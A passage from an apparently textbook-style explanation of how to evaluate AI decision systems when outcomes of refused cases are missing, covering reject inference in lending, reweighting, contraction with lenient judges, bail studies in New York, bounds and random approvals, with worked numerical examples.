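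Another fix is to count every refused applicant as a default. The AI then scores 23.3%, and no AI could improve its score by approving someone the officers refused, however good the applicant. This makes the officers' refusals correct by definition, so the evaluator is again measuring agreement with human labels. The medical datasets that Chang and Wiens studied use the opposite convention and count untested patients as healthy. Applied to loans, that convention would give the AI a score of 6.7%. Using either convention amounts to choosing one end of the range.

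A more careful evaluator trains a model on the 600 loans with known outcomes and uses it to predict the missing ones. If the model predicts an average default risk of 12% for the 100 added applicants, the AI's estimated default rate is 52 out of 600, or 8.7%.

Reweighting uses only real outcomes, but counts some of them more than once. If the officers approved one in five applicants with a certain kind of record, each approved applicant of that kind counts five times, to represent the four refused applicants as well. In general, each approved case gets a weight of 1 / P(D = 1 | X). *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with predicted outcomes. The combined estimate can still be accurate if either the model of the outcomes or the model of the approvals is wrong, as long as the other is right.

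### What prediction and reweighting assume

Both methods, alone or combined, need two assumptions. One is that nothing unrecorded drove the human decision, or at least nothing that also predicts the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

If approved and refused applicants with the same record are equally risky, statisticians call the missing outcomes *missing at random*. The name is confusing, because the lender may have refused people for excellent reasons, as long as those reasons are in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) distinguishes this from two other cases. Outcomes missing *completely* at random would, in lending, require approving people by lottery. Outcomes are missing *not* at random if approval is still related to repayment after allowing for everything on record. This can happen when staff overrule the scorecard. For example, they may refuse an applicant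 with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) that is not in the evaluator's data.

The other assumption is that every type of case has some chance of human approval, or P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for every X. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this rarely reasonable. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, which would leave a model with no released defendants of that kind to learn from. The online lender Lending Club funded nobody with a credit score below 662 in 2014, and 66% of the applications it declined were below that score (Bücker, 2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*). Reweighting can't help with these applicants because no funded borrower had a score that low, so any prediction about them is an extrapolation.

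The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If a lender follows a fixed formula, it has recorded every reason for its decisions, but it approves nobody below the cut-off. If it lets staff make exceptions, it approves some borrowers with weak records, but probably for reasons that aren't on file.

Even when such exceptions exist, they may be too few to be of much use. Bücker reanalysed data from a German bank that he and his colleagues had first studied in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted borrowers defaulted. The usual measure of how much information remains after reweighting is

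effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A few accepted borrowers with weak records stood in for so many refused ones that this bank's 4,000 loans provided about as much information as 342 evenly weighted loans. When Bücker used the original study's model, which allowed acceptance to depend on whether the borrower would default, the equivalent number fell to 154.

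That model was meant to correct for unrecorded reasons, and it needs a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts default but has no separate influence on the lender's decision. The original study used the number of months the applicant had lived at the current address. The bank had ignored it, but Bücker found that it did not predict default. Of the 13 characteristics on the scorecard, only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, and the bank had relied on it. He found no usable variable in the Lending Club data either. He argues that this is to be expected, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them.

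### When loan officers know more than the record

Suppose that 200 applicants have identical records. In conversation, a loan officer learns that half of them are about to lose their jobs. Of the 100 with secure jobs, 10 would default, and the officer approves 90 of them. Of the 100 with insecure jobs, 50 would default, and the officer approves 10. Assume that default rates within each half are the same whether or not the officer approves:

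| | Applicants | Would default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| **Refused** | 100 | 46 | 46% |

A model that uses only the record and the approved loans predicts a 14% risk for the refused applicants, whose actual risk is more than three times as high. Reweighting doesn't correct this. Because the officer approved half of the applicants, each approved applicant counts twice, which gives an estimate of 28 defaults among the 200 applicants instead of the true 60.

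The same could be true of the 100 loans that the AI would add. If their true default rate is 30% instead of the predicted 12%, the AI's overall default rate is 11.7%, which is worse than that of the officers it seemed to beat. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, reject inference in this situation rests entirely on expert judgment, and nobody can test the result against the data.

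Unrecorded facts can even make a model rank the missing cases backwards. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied three models that use electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict who will need a stent or bypass surgery. The models learned from patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive test that is the only way to confirm a blocked artery. Among such patients, the models ranked someone who had a stent or surgery above someone who had neither in 74% to 77% of pairs. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the models ranked someone who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days above someone who didn't in 38% to 48% of pairs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

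Schubert and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors suspect it for other reasons, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among patients with the same ECG, let a be the share of those with hidden disease whom doctors test, and b the share of the others whom they test. Then

odds of hidden disease if tested = overall odds × a / b

odds of hidden disease if untested = overall odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

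Suppose that 10% of patients with a normal-looking ECG have hidden disease, and that doctors test 90% of the patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Half of the tested patients then have hidden disease, but only about 1% of the untested ones do. A model trained on the tested patients can learn to associate a normal-looking ECG with high risk.

Needing a stent and having a cardiac event within 30 days are different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models at a hospital in Chongqing and evaluated them on the same untested patients and 30-day events. Models trained to detect three kinds of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.31. This difference makes their explanation much more convincing. In their simulation, reweighting by the true probability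 of being tested prevented the reversal, but reweighting by the recorded inputs didn't. Calculating the true probability required the information that the model lacked.

The loan AI could fail in the same way. If officers approve people with poor credit scores only when they know something reassuring about them, poor scores will look fairly harmless among approved loans. The AI may then approve applicants with poor scores whom the officers refused because they knew nothing reassuring about them.

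### When the decision-maker is prejudiced

The loan officer in the example refused people for a good reason. When the reason is prejudice, the refused applicants can instead be safer than they look on paper. Suppose officers refuse newcomers to a town and approve locals with the same record. Perhaps newcomers had to be more careful with money to build that record, and only 10% of them would default, compared with 20% of the locals. A model trained on the approved locals would predict a 20% default rate for the newcomers, twice their true risk.

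Prejudice usually comes mixed with real information, and the result is then less obvious. Take the 200 applicants with identical records and call them group A. Group B also has 100 people with secure jobs and 100 with insecure ones, and the same risks. But the officers are stricter with group B, and approve only 30 of those with secure jobs and none of the others:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
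| **Default rate, all applicants** | 30% | 30% |
| **Default rate, approved** | 14% | 10% |
| **Default rate, refused** | 46% | 34% |

The refused applicants in group B are safer than those in group A because many of them have secure jobs. The approved ones are safer too, because the officers accepted only the best. A model given each applicant's group will therefore rate group B as the *better* risk, although the groups are identical. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that this reversal can happen in hiring. If managers are prejudiced against African American applicants, those they hire have to be unusually good, and an algorithm trained on the employees' performance may hire more African Americans than it would if the managers had been fair.

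The reversal doesn't mean that prejudice in selective labels cancels itself out, because it happens only when the labels are outcomes. An AI trained on the officers' decisions would refuse group B too. And if an evaluator checks for fairness by comparing default rates among approved borrowers, the officers' harsh treatment of group B produces a four-point difference between two equally risky groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that any disparity measure that depends on outcomes can mislead when it is calculated only from accepted people. The approval rates, 50% for group A and 15% for group B, are a better warning sign here.

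### Narrowing the range

The range of 6.7% to 23.3% for the AI's default rate requires no assumptions about the refused applicants. An evaluator can narrow the range by making some assumptions about them, without reducing it to a single number.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) set a limit on how much refused and approved cases with the same record may differ. In the loan example, approved applicants with similar records suggest that 12 of the 100 added borrowers would default. If the evaluator assumes that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones with the same record, but no more than 1.5 times as risky, then 12 to 18 would default. The AI's default rate would then be between 8.7% and 9.7%, which is lower than the officers' rate. Its advantage disappears once refused applicants are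 about 1.67 times as risky (20 divided by 12). The evaluator then has to judge whether the true ratio is likely to reach this *breakdown* level, which was 3.3 in the example of the insecure jobs.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences, the credit score they tested seemed more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They then calculated how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

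Applicants' other debts offer some evidence about the ratio. Blattner and Nelson followed the credit reports of approved and refused applicants. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their report, and the refused applicants defaulted more often on their other debts. Defaulting on other debts is only a proxy, because someone who falls behind on a credit card may keep paying the mortgage, and an applicant who was refused a loan has one less debt to repay.

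Sometimes the evaluator knows the total even though the individual outcomes are missing. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those women received a cancer diagnosis. National statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2%, so the rate among untested women should be roughly 1%:

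(2% − 0.51 × 3%) / 0.49 = 1%

Without this constraint, the model estimated that the risk of cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts earlier research. Younger women rarely have mammograms, so the ones who do are at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the false decline disappeared. The researchers also assumed that certain characteristics, such as height, influence testing decisions only through their effect on cancer risk. As a check, they looked at untested women who came back for a later visit. Of the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is encouraging, though women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't.

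Knowing the total number of defaults would help less with the loans. Suppose that 15% of all 1,000 applicants would default. The officers approved 60 of those 150 defaulters, which leaves 90 among the 400 refused applicants. The 100 refused applicants that the AI would approve could include anywhere from none to all 90 of them, so the AI's highest possible default rate only falls from 23.3% to 21.7%. If the evaluator also assumes that these 100 are no riskier than the average refused applicant, the maximum falls to 10.4%, still slightly above the officers' 10%. The evaluator would need good evidence for that assumption, given how badly the ECG models ranked untested patients. Lenders also have no equivalent of national cancer statistics, because nobody records how many refused applicants would have repaid.

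### Accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

US employment law can require an employer to replace a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if an alternative would serve its legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. A regulator may therefore want to know whether a better algorithm exists, which is hard to determine when many outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that in some cases a better algorithm exists whatever the missing outcomes are.

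Liu and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and accuracy as the share of correct decisions in each group. Only accuracy depends on outcomes, which are unknown for refused applicants. Among those with any given record, the share who would default could be anything from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues show that the least favorable assumption for any alternative algorithm is that the existing one was right about every missing case. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups under that assumption, without widening the gap in approval rates, then it is more accurate however the missing cases would have turned out.

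For example, suppose that the existing algorithm approves a certain type of applicant. Out of 100 such applicants, officers refused 20 and made loans to 80, of whom 60 defaulted. Even if all 20 refused applicants would have repaid, refusing all 100 would be right in 60 cases and approving them in only 40. If only 40 of the 80 had defaulted, approving all 100 would be right in 60 cases if the 20 would all have repaid, but in only 40 if they would all have defaulted, so the data couldn't show which decision was better.

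If no alternative passes this test, there might be no better algorithm, or there might be one that can't be identified because outcomes are missing. The method also requires some observed defaults and some observed repayments for every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover people whom lenders never approve. Liu and colleagues can calculate the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness only if outcomes are missing at random and every type of applicant has a reasonable chance of approval. They are still developing software and applications to real data.

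### Testing officers who use the AI

A lender can get an exact comparison if it tests the AI as an adviser. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that works as follows. The lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Officers working alone approve 600 of the first group, and 540 repay. Officers who see the AI's advice approve 600 of the second group, and 550 repay. Nobody knows how many good borrowers the officers refused in either group. But because the lender divided the applicants at random, both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers, so the officers with the AI's advice must have refused about 10 fewer. (With groups this small, a difference of 10 could easily be chance.)

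This counts both kinds of mistake, which matters because they affect different people. A default costs the lender money and appears in its records, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, and the records don't show that it was a mistake.

The trial measures how well officers decide with the AI's help. An AI that decided alone would approve some people whom officers in both groups would have refused, and the trial has no outcomes for those people. The lender could make some of those loans anyway to see what happens, or compare strict officers with lenient ones, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do in their contraction method.

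## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Some applicants whom a strict loan officer would refuse get a loan because a more lenient colleague happens to handle their file. Their repayments then show whether the strict officer's refusals make sense. Courts produce the same kind of evidence when one judge jails a defendant before trial and another releases a similar defendant. Court records then show whether the released defendant came back for his hearing.

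An evaluator can use this comparison only if the decision-makers differ in *leniency*, the share of comparable cases they approve, and if their cases are comparable. A judge who handles all the violent cases will release few people even if she is lenient. In many courts, though, a defendant's judge depends mainly on who is on duty. Researchers call this *quasi-random assignment* because the effect is much the same as assigning judges by lottery.

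### How contraction works

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced *contraction*, a test that uses differences in how strict human decision-makers are to compare them with an AI. The paper applied the test to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

In an invented city, the most lenient judge gets 1,000 defendants and releases 900 of them, of whom 180 miss a court date. The strict judges release 700 of every 1,000, and 105 miss a date. To find out whether an AI would choose better than the strict judges, the evaluator does the following:

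1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are all known.
2. Have the AI rank them by their risk of missing court. (It must not have learned from these cases.)
3. Remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of the strict judges. Here that means removing 200, which leaves 700.
4. Count the missed court dates among those who remain, and divide by all 1,000 defendants. If 90 of the 700 missed a date, the result is 9%.
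5. Compare this with the strict judges' 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5%.

At the same release rate, the AI has 15 fewer missed dates than the strict judges. Its ranking clearly helps, because removing 200 people at random would have left about 140 missed dates instead of 90. But its lead over the strict judges could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 3,000 cases on each side for a difference of this size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

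Contraction handles unobservables (facts that a judge saw but the data lack) better than prediction or reweighting does, because it counts only outcomes that happened. If the strict judges learn something useful by talking to defendants, fewer of the people they release will miss court, and the AI will have to beat that lower rate.

The comparison is valid only if judges affect the outcome solely by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also has her clerk phone defendants the day before each hearing, fewer of them will miss it, and evaluators will wrongly credit the AI with the reduction.

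The 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained limit what the method can show. The evaluator can't test the AI at any release rate above 90%. Those 100 also stay in jail whatever the AI predicts about them, so the 9% describes a lenient judge and an AI working one after the other. Suppose that the AI, deciding alone, would release 60 of the 100 and detain 60 more of the other 900 to keep its release rate the same. If 75 of the 640 people it still releases from the lenient judge's group missed a date, its total could be anywhere from 75 to 135, depending on how many of the 60 would have missed theirs. The strict judges' total of 105 is in the middle of that range, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the AI did better. The range is narrow only if the lenient judge detains few people or the AI would detain most of the same ones.

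According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025), Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later applied the approach to immigration detention, where quasi-random assignment to prisons with different release rates made the comparison possible.

### Bail in New York City

New York's bail judges decide whom to detain by predicting who would fail to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that such predictions are enormously difficult for anyone, including experienced judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities.

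The five researchers who proposed contraction also carried out the best-known study of these judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases, tested it on others, and grouped the judges by leniency to see which additional defendants the stricter ones jailed. These defendants came from across the range of predicted risk. If judges differed only in how much risk they would tolerate, the stricter ones would have jailed the next-riskiest defendants instead. Jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have prevented more missed court dates.

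In a larger simulation, the algorithm decided every case. It reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These figures are less certain than those from the comparison of strict and lenient judges, because an algorithm that chooses among all defendants will release some whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to use similar defendants who were released to estimate what those people would have done.

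The judges may also have been trying to prevent something other than missed court dates. New York law told them to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return, but a judge who worries about violence may detain a dangerous man who would have attended every hearing. That decision looks like a mistake if it is scored only on missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted-payoff bias*. They checked for it by counting other outcomes, and found that the algorithm's decisions would also have reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities in detention. This check addresses the problem well for aims that are recorded in the data. But a judge who releases a mother so that her children aren't left alone, and accepts some risk that she'll miss her hearing, has an aim that the researchers can't score.

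### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction doesn't show how many defendants would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if judges released them all. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, 2020) needed that number, separately for Black and white defendants, to measure discrimination in New York. A defendant has *misconduct potential* if either outcome would follow release. They define discrimination as releasing defendants of one race more often than defendants of the other when their misconduct potential is equal. This includes indirect discrimination, such as relying heavily on criminal records that reflect biased policing.

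The average misconduct risk would be easy to estimate if there were what Arnold and colleagues call a "supremely lenient" judge, who releases nearly everyone. Her released defendants would be a fair sample of all defendants, so their misconduct rate would be close to the average. New York has no such judge, though some release 85% or more of defendants. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fitted a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

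With the average risk in hand, the rest is arithmetic. Among defendants who would have caused no trouble,

share released = release rate × (1 − misconduct rate among the released) / (1 − average risk)

In the New York data, judges released 76% of white defendants, of whom 27% committed misconduct, and 69% of Black defendants, of whom 34% did. If the average misconduct risk is 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants, the formula gives release rates of about 85% and 81% for those who would not have committed misconduct. This calculation leaves out differences between courtrooms and times, which the study adjusts for. A similar formula gives the release rates for defendants who would have committed misconduct.

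Overall, white defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. How much of that gap counts as discrimination depends on how one draws the line:

| Fitted line | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Share of the gap due to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 33.8% | 40.0% | 79% |
| **Quadratic curve** | 31.9% | 39.4% | 79% |
| **Local fit, mainly to the most lenient judges** | 34.6% | 43.6% | 62% |

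Arnold and colleagues prefer the local fit, which is flexible and gives the most cautious estimate. Under this fit, discrimination accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, and about 87% of the judges discriminate against Black defendants. Stricter judges tend to discriminate more, and newly appointed judges tend to discriminate less.

To test the extrapolation, they predicted each defendant's chance of misconduct from the defendant's record. They could do this for detained people too, so they knew the true average prediction. Extending the lines gave a close estimate of that average for both groups, although for white defendants it fell just outside the 95% range. This is reassuring about the shape of the lines, but the predictions use only recorded facts, so the test can't show whether unrecorded facts would bend the lines.

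Another limitation is that "misconduct" includes rearrest. If biased policing inflates Black defendants' rearrest rates, the estimate of discrimination by judges is probably too low.

### Using lenient judges to correct an algorithm

The extrapolated averages can also improve an algorithm. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) starts with a conventional model, trained only on released defendants, that predicts misconduct from 12 facts about a defendant's record and current charge. The model does not use race. Among people with the same misconduct potential, it still gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 8% in relative terms.

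The inputs caused this difference. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction, for instance, than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the model treated such convictions as a sign of risk. The correction subtracts that excess from each input before training:

adjusted input = input − Γ × (1 for a Black defendant, 0 for a white one)

Here Γ is the average difference in the input between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential. Nobody observes the misconduct potential of detained defendants, so Arnold and colleagues estimated its average and its correlations with race and the other inputs by extrapolating from the lenient judges, as before.

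The corrected model had no racial gap in scores among people with the same misconduct potential, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes. That correction alone reduced the error by 12.5% and left the gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap as well slightly reduced accuracy. Adjusting the inputs using only data on released defendants removed nearly all of the gap, so in New York an evaluator who cared only about that gap could have done this without using the lenient judges.

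The 12.1% error for the full population includes detained defendants, whose outcomes were not observed, so calculating it depends on the same extrapolation as the model. The adjustment also uses each defendant's race explicitly, which could expose a court to a legal claim of unequal treatment even though the adjustment is meant to treat people equally.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many courts now show judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether these overrides improve decisions, using records from a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted such a tool early.

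A judge may override the algorithm often only because they want to release more people than it recommends. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been detained, so the researchers estimated the group's misconduct rate by extrapolating from judges who had released nearly all defendants with such scores. They repeated this at many cut-offs to cover the range of release rates.

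On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when misconduct was limited to missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes alone, so a different legal aim is unlikely to explain why most judges did worse.

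The good and bad judges used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to news that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable improvement in results.

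Some of the better judges' advantage may come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. They more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release, and if that helps, it prevented misconduct that the algorithm would otherwise have predicted correctly.

In this city, an AI that disagreed with the judges' overrides would usually have been right, unless it disagreed with one of the best 10% of judges. An agreement rate pooled across all judges would count both kinds of disagreement as errors. The best judges' decisions might be a much better reference standard, if the evaluator had enough cases to identify those judges reliably. Years of experience and political affiliation wouldn't help identify them. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

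### Skill as well as leniency

Studies that compare strict and lenient judges often assume that all of them would rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release. A lenient judge would then release everyone a strict judge releases, and some others. Economists call this assumption *monotonicity*. Angelova and colleagues point out that in the bail setting it effectively requires every judge to be equally good at predicting misconduct, and their own results show that judges differ in this ability.

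Decision-makers can differ in skill as well as caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If all the radiologists had read the images equally well, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so they were also worse at telling who was ill. This makes some sense, because a doctor who can't read an image with confidence, and who fears missing a case, has reason to diagnose pneumonia whenever in doubt. A researcher who attributed all the differences between radiologists to caution would draw badly wrong conclusions about the extra patients diagnosed by the more cautious ones.

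For the bail estimates, a simple model by Arnold and colleagues shows how much skill can matter:

misconduct rate among the released = average risk − ½ × skill × (1 − release rate)

Skill is 0 for a judge who releases people at random, and it rises as the judge gets better at detaining the risky ones. If the average risk is 30%, a strict judge with a skill of 0.4 who releases 70% of defendants will see a misconduct rate of 24%. A lenient judge with the same skill who releases 90% will see 28%, and a line through these two points correctly reaches 30% at full release. If the lenient judge's skill is only 0.2, her rate is 29% and the line reaches 31.5%. If it is 0.6, her rate is 27% and the line reaches 28.5%. An error of 1.5 points matters when the estimated difference in risk between Black and white defendants is only 6 to 9 points.

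In the model, a straight line still gives the right answer however much judges differ in skill, provided that lenient judges are on average neither better nor worse than strict ones, because the mistakes then cancel out across many judges. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, a quadratic curve gives the right answer instead. Angelova and colleagues found that their high-skill judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which supports using a line. But they had measured skill by extrapolating, so this evidence is partly circular.

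Contraction has a similar problem because it starts from the choices of one or a few lenient judges. Suppose that 240 of every 1,000 defendants in the invented city would miss court if released. If a lenient judge detains 100 defendants, a very good one might detain 80 of those 240, while one who chose at random would detain 24. The AI would then start with 160 future absentees among the 900 released defendants in the first case and 216 in the second. With the good judge, part of the AI's lead over the strict judges would come from her skill. Repeating the test with several lenient judges gives some protection, as does comparing the AI's removals with random removals from the same group.

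### Settling for a range

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about skill can still calculate bounds. Each judge's own cases give a range for the share of all defendants who would miss court. The lowest value counts only the released people who did miss it, and the highest adds everyone the judge detained. If the judges' caseloads are comparable, the true share has to lie within every judge's range at once. Adding a careless judge to the invented city gives:

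| | Released | Missed court | Share of all 1,000 who would miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most lenient judge** | 900 | 180 | 18% to 28% |
| **Careless judge** | 800 | 190 | 19% to 39% |
| **Strict judge** | 700 | 105 | 10.5% to 40.5% |
| **All three together** | | | 19% to 28% |

Differences in skill do no harm here and can narrow the range. The careless judge released so many people who then missed court that her cases raise the lower bound. If the ranges didn't overlap and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, the evaluator would know that the caseloads weren't comparable or that the judges affected the outcome in some other way.

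Chen, Li and Mao put this on a general footing by treating the decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*. This is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Under one further condition, an instrumental variable yields an exact number instead of a range:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

Z identifies the decision-maker, D is 1 for an approval, Y is 1 for a bad outcome, X is the record, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With only two judges, the formula divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases. For the lenient and the strict judge, that is (180 − 105) / (900 − 700), or 37.5%. This must be too high, because the upper bound is 28%. The formula in effect calculates the rate for the extra 200 people whom the lenient judge released, who are riskier than average, and applies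 it to everyone.

The further condition rules out this situation. It holds if the record contains everything that predicts the outcome, or if the unrecorded facts that influence decisions are unrelated to those that influence outcomes. It also holds if unrecorded facts raise or lower every decision-maker's chance of approving a case by the same amount. Chen, Li and Mao consider the condition too strong for many real settings. Their alternative method trains a model to minimize the highest error rate the bounds allow.

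They compared the two approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. To do this, they simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers would have refused. The method based on bounds did better than the exact method, even on data generated to satisfy the exact method's condition, probably because dividing one noisy estimate by another is unstable. The bounds method's advantage over simply training on the approved loans also grew as unrecorded facts had more influence on the officers' decisions. Because the officers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real officers differ from one another.

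Bounds can also show that a particular judge makes mistakes, without any claim about how skilled the other judges are. Rambachan developed a test for this, which works roughly as follows. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 type A defendants, and 25 of them miss court. Of 100 type B defendants, she releases 60, of whom 8 miss court, and detains 40. A lenient judge releases 95 of 100 comparable type B defendants, and 15 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total would be 20. The strict judge's 100 type B defendants should therefore also include at most 20 who would miss court if released. Eight of them were among those she released, so at most 12 of the 40 she detained would have missed court. She therefore detained type B defendants whose rate of missing court would have been at most 30%, while releasing type A defendants whose rate was 50%.

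The judge releases people with a 50% risk and detains people with a risk of 30% or less. No level of caution explains both decisions. Private information doesn't explain them either, because if she had used it well, the defendants she released would never be riskier than those she detained. Her decisions can be defended only if she had a legitimate reason other than risk to treat the two types of defendants differently.

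Rambachan applied his method to New York's judges and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The 20% is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that would be mistakes under any assumption about the missing outcomes, so the other 80% may include many judges whose mistakes it can't prove. The figure is compatible with the 90% that Angelova and colleagues report, since theirs comes from a different city, compares judges with an algorithm, and relies on extrapolation.

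### Refusals that every decision-maker shares

All of these methods require someone to have approved the kind of case in question. If every loan officer in a bank refuses newcomers to the town, even the most lenient officer's files contain no repayment records for newcomers. The bounds on the newcomers' default rate are then 0% and 100%, however many officers the bank employs. Reweighting requires that every kind of record have some chance of approval, and Chen, Li and Mao extend that requirement to cases that differ only in unrecorded ways.

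A bias that all decision-makers share produces this gap. Contraction can't detect it, because the newcomers drop out before the AI ranks anybody, so the AI's result is the same whether it would refuse or approve them. If only nine out of ten officers refuse newcomers, the tenth officer's loans can reveal the mistake. The method is therefore good at finding errors that individuals make, but it can't find errors that a whole profession shares.

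Extrapolation is more misleading because it still produces a number. For example, if judges release 80%, 85% and 90% of defendants and see misconduct rates of 22%, 23% and 24% among those released, a straight line through these points reaches 26% at full release. That would require misconduct by 44% of the remaining tenth, whom even the most lenient judge detains. But if every judge detains these defendants out of prejudice, and only 5% of them would commit misconduct, the true average is 22.1%. The judges' records would look the same in both cases.

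In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that consistent decisions limit contraction and similar methods. Their remedy treats consistent decisions as correct, which substitutes the experts' opinion for the missing outcomes and assumes that the experts share no bias. When they repeated their simulations of biased experts, hiding the outcomes of refused cases from the models during training, the remedy still failed where all the experts shared the bias.

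An evaluator can at least locate the gap by sorting cases by type and checking how often the most lenient decision-makers approve each one. This will show which types almost nobody approves, as long as the record distinguishes them. For example, if every reviewer in an insurer's department demands six weeks of treatment before an MRI, the check would show that patients without those six weeks are almost never approved. The evaluator should report the AI's performance on such cases as unknown, separately from its score on the rest. Learning more would require someone to approve a few of these cases.

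## Outcomes of cases that would normally be refused

If every loan officer in a bank refuses a certain kind of applicant, the bank can find out whether the refusals are right by lending to a few of those applicants anyway. If the applicants are chosen at random, the outcomes of their loans are the best evidence an evaluator can get about refused cases. But this method is expensive, and in some fields it would be dangerous, so evaluators often have to use weaker evidence.

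### Approving people at random

Monedo, an online lender, made very small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. It normally used a scorecard to choose borrowers, but it also approved 1,967 applicants at random, without scoring them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues analysed these loans in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Among borrowers approved in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

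The random sample includes some people whom the scorecard would have approved. Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that about 73% to 84% of the people it normally refused would have fallen behind. Most of its refusals therefore made sense for the lender, but roughly one in six to one in four of those refused would have been good borrowers.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to measure how far ordinary evaluation goes wrong. They built scorecards from the normally approved loans, estimated in several ways how well these would work on all applicants, and checked each estimate against the random sample. One measure was the chance that a scorecard rates a borrower who will fall behind as riskier than one who won't (about 80% in the random sample). The other was the share of bad loans among the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores (about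 24%). The table gives the typical error of each method in percentage points:

| | Error in the ranking measure | Error in the share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| **Use approved loans only** | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| **Reweight the approved loans** | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| **Combine reweighting with predicted outcomes** | not applicable | 11.7 |
| **Fill in missing outcomes from old risk scores** | 1.1 | 1.3 |
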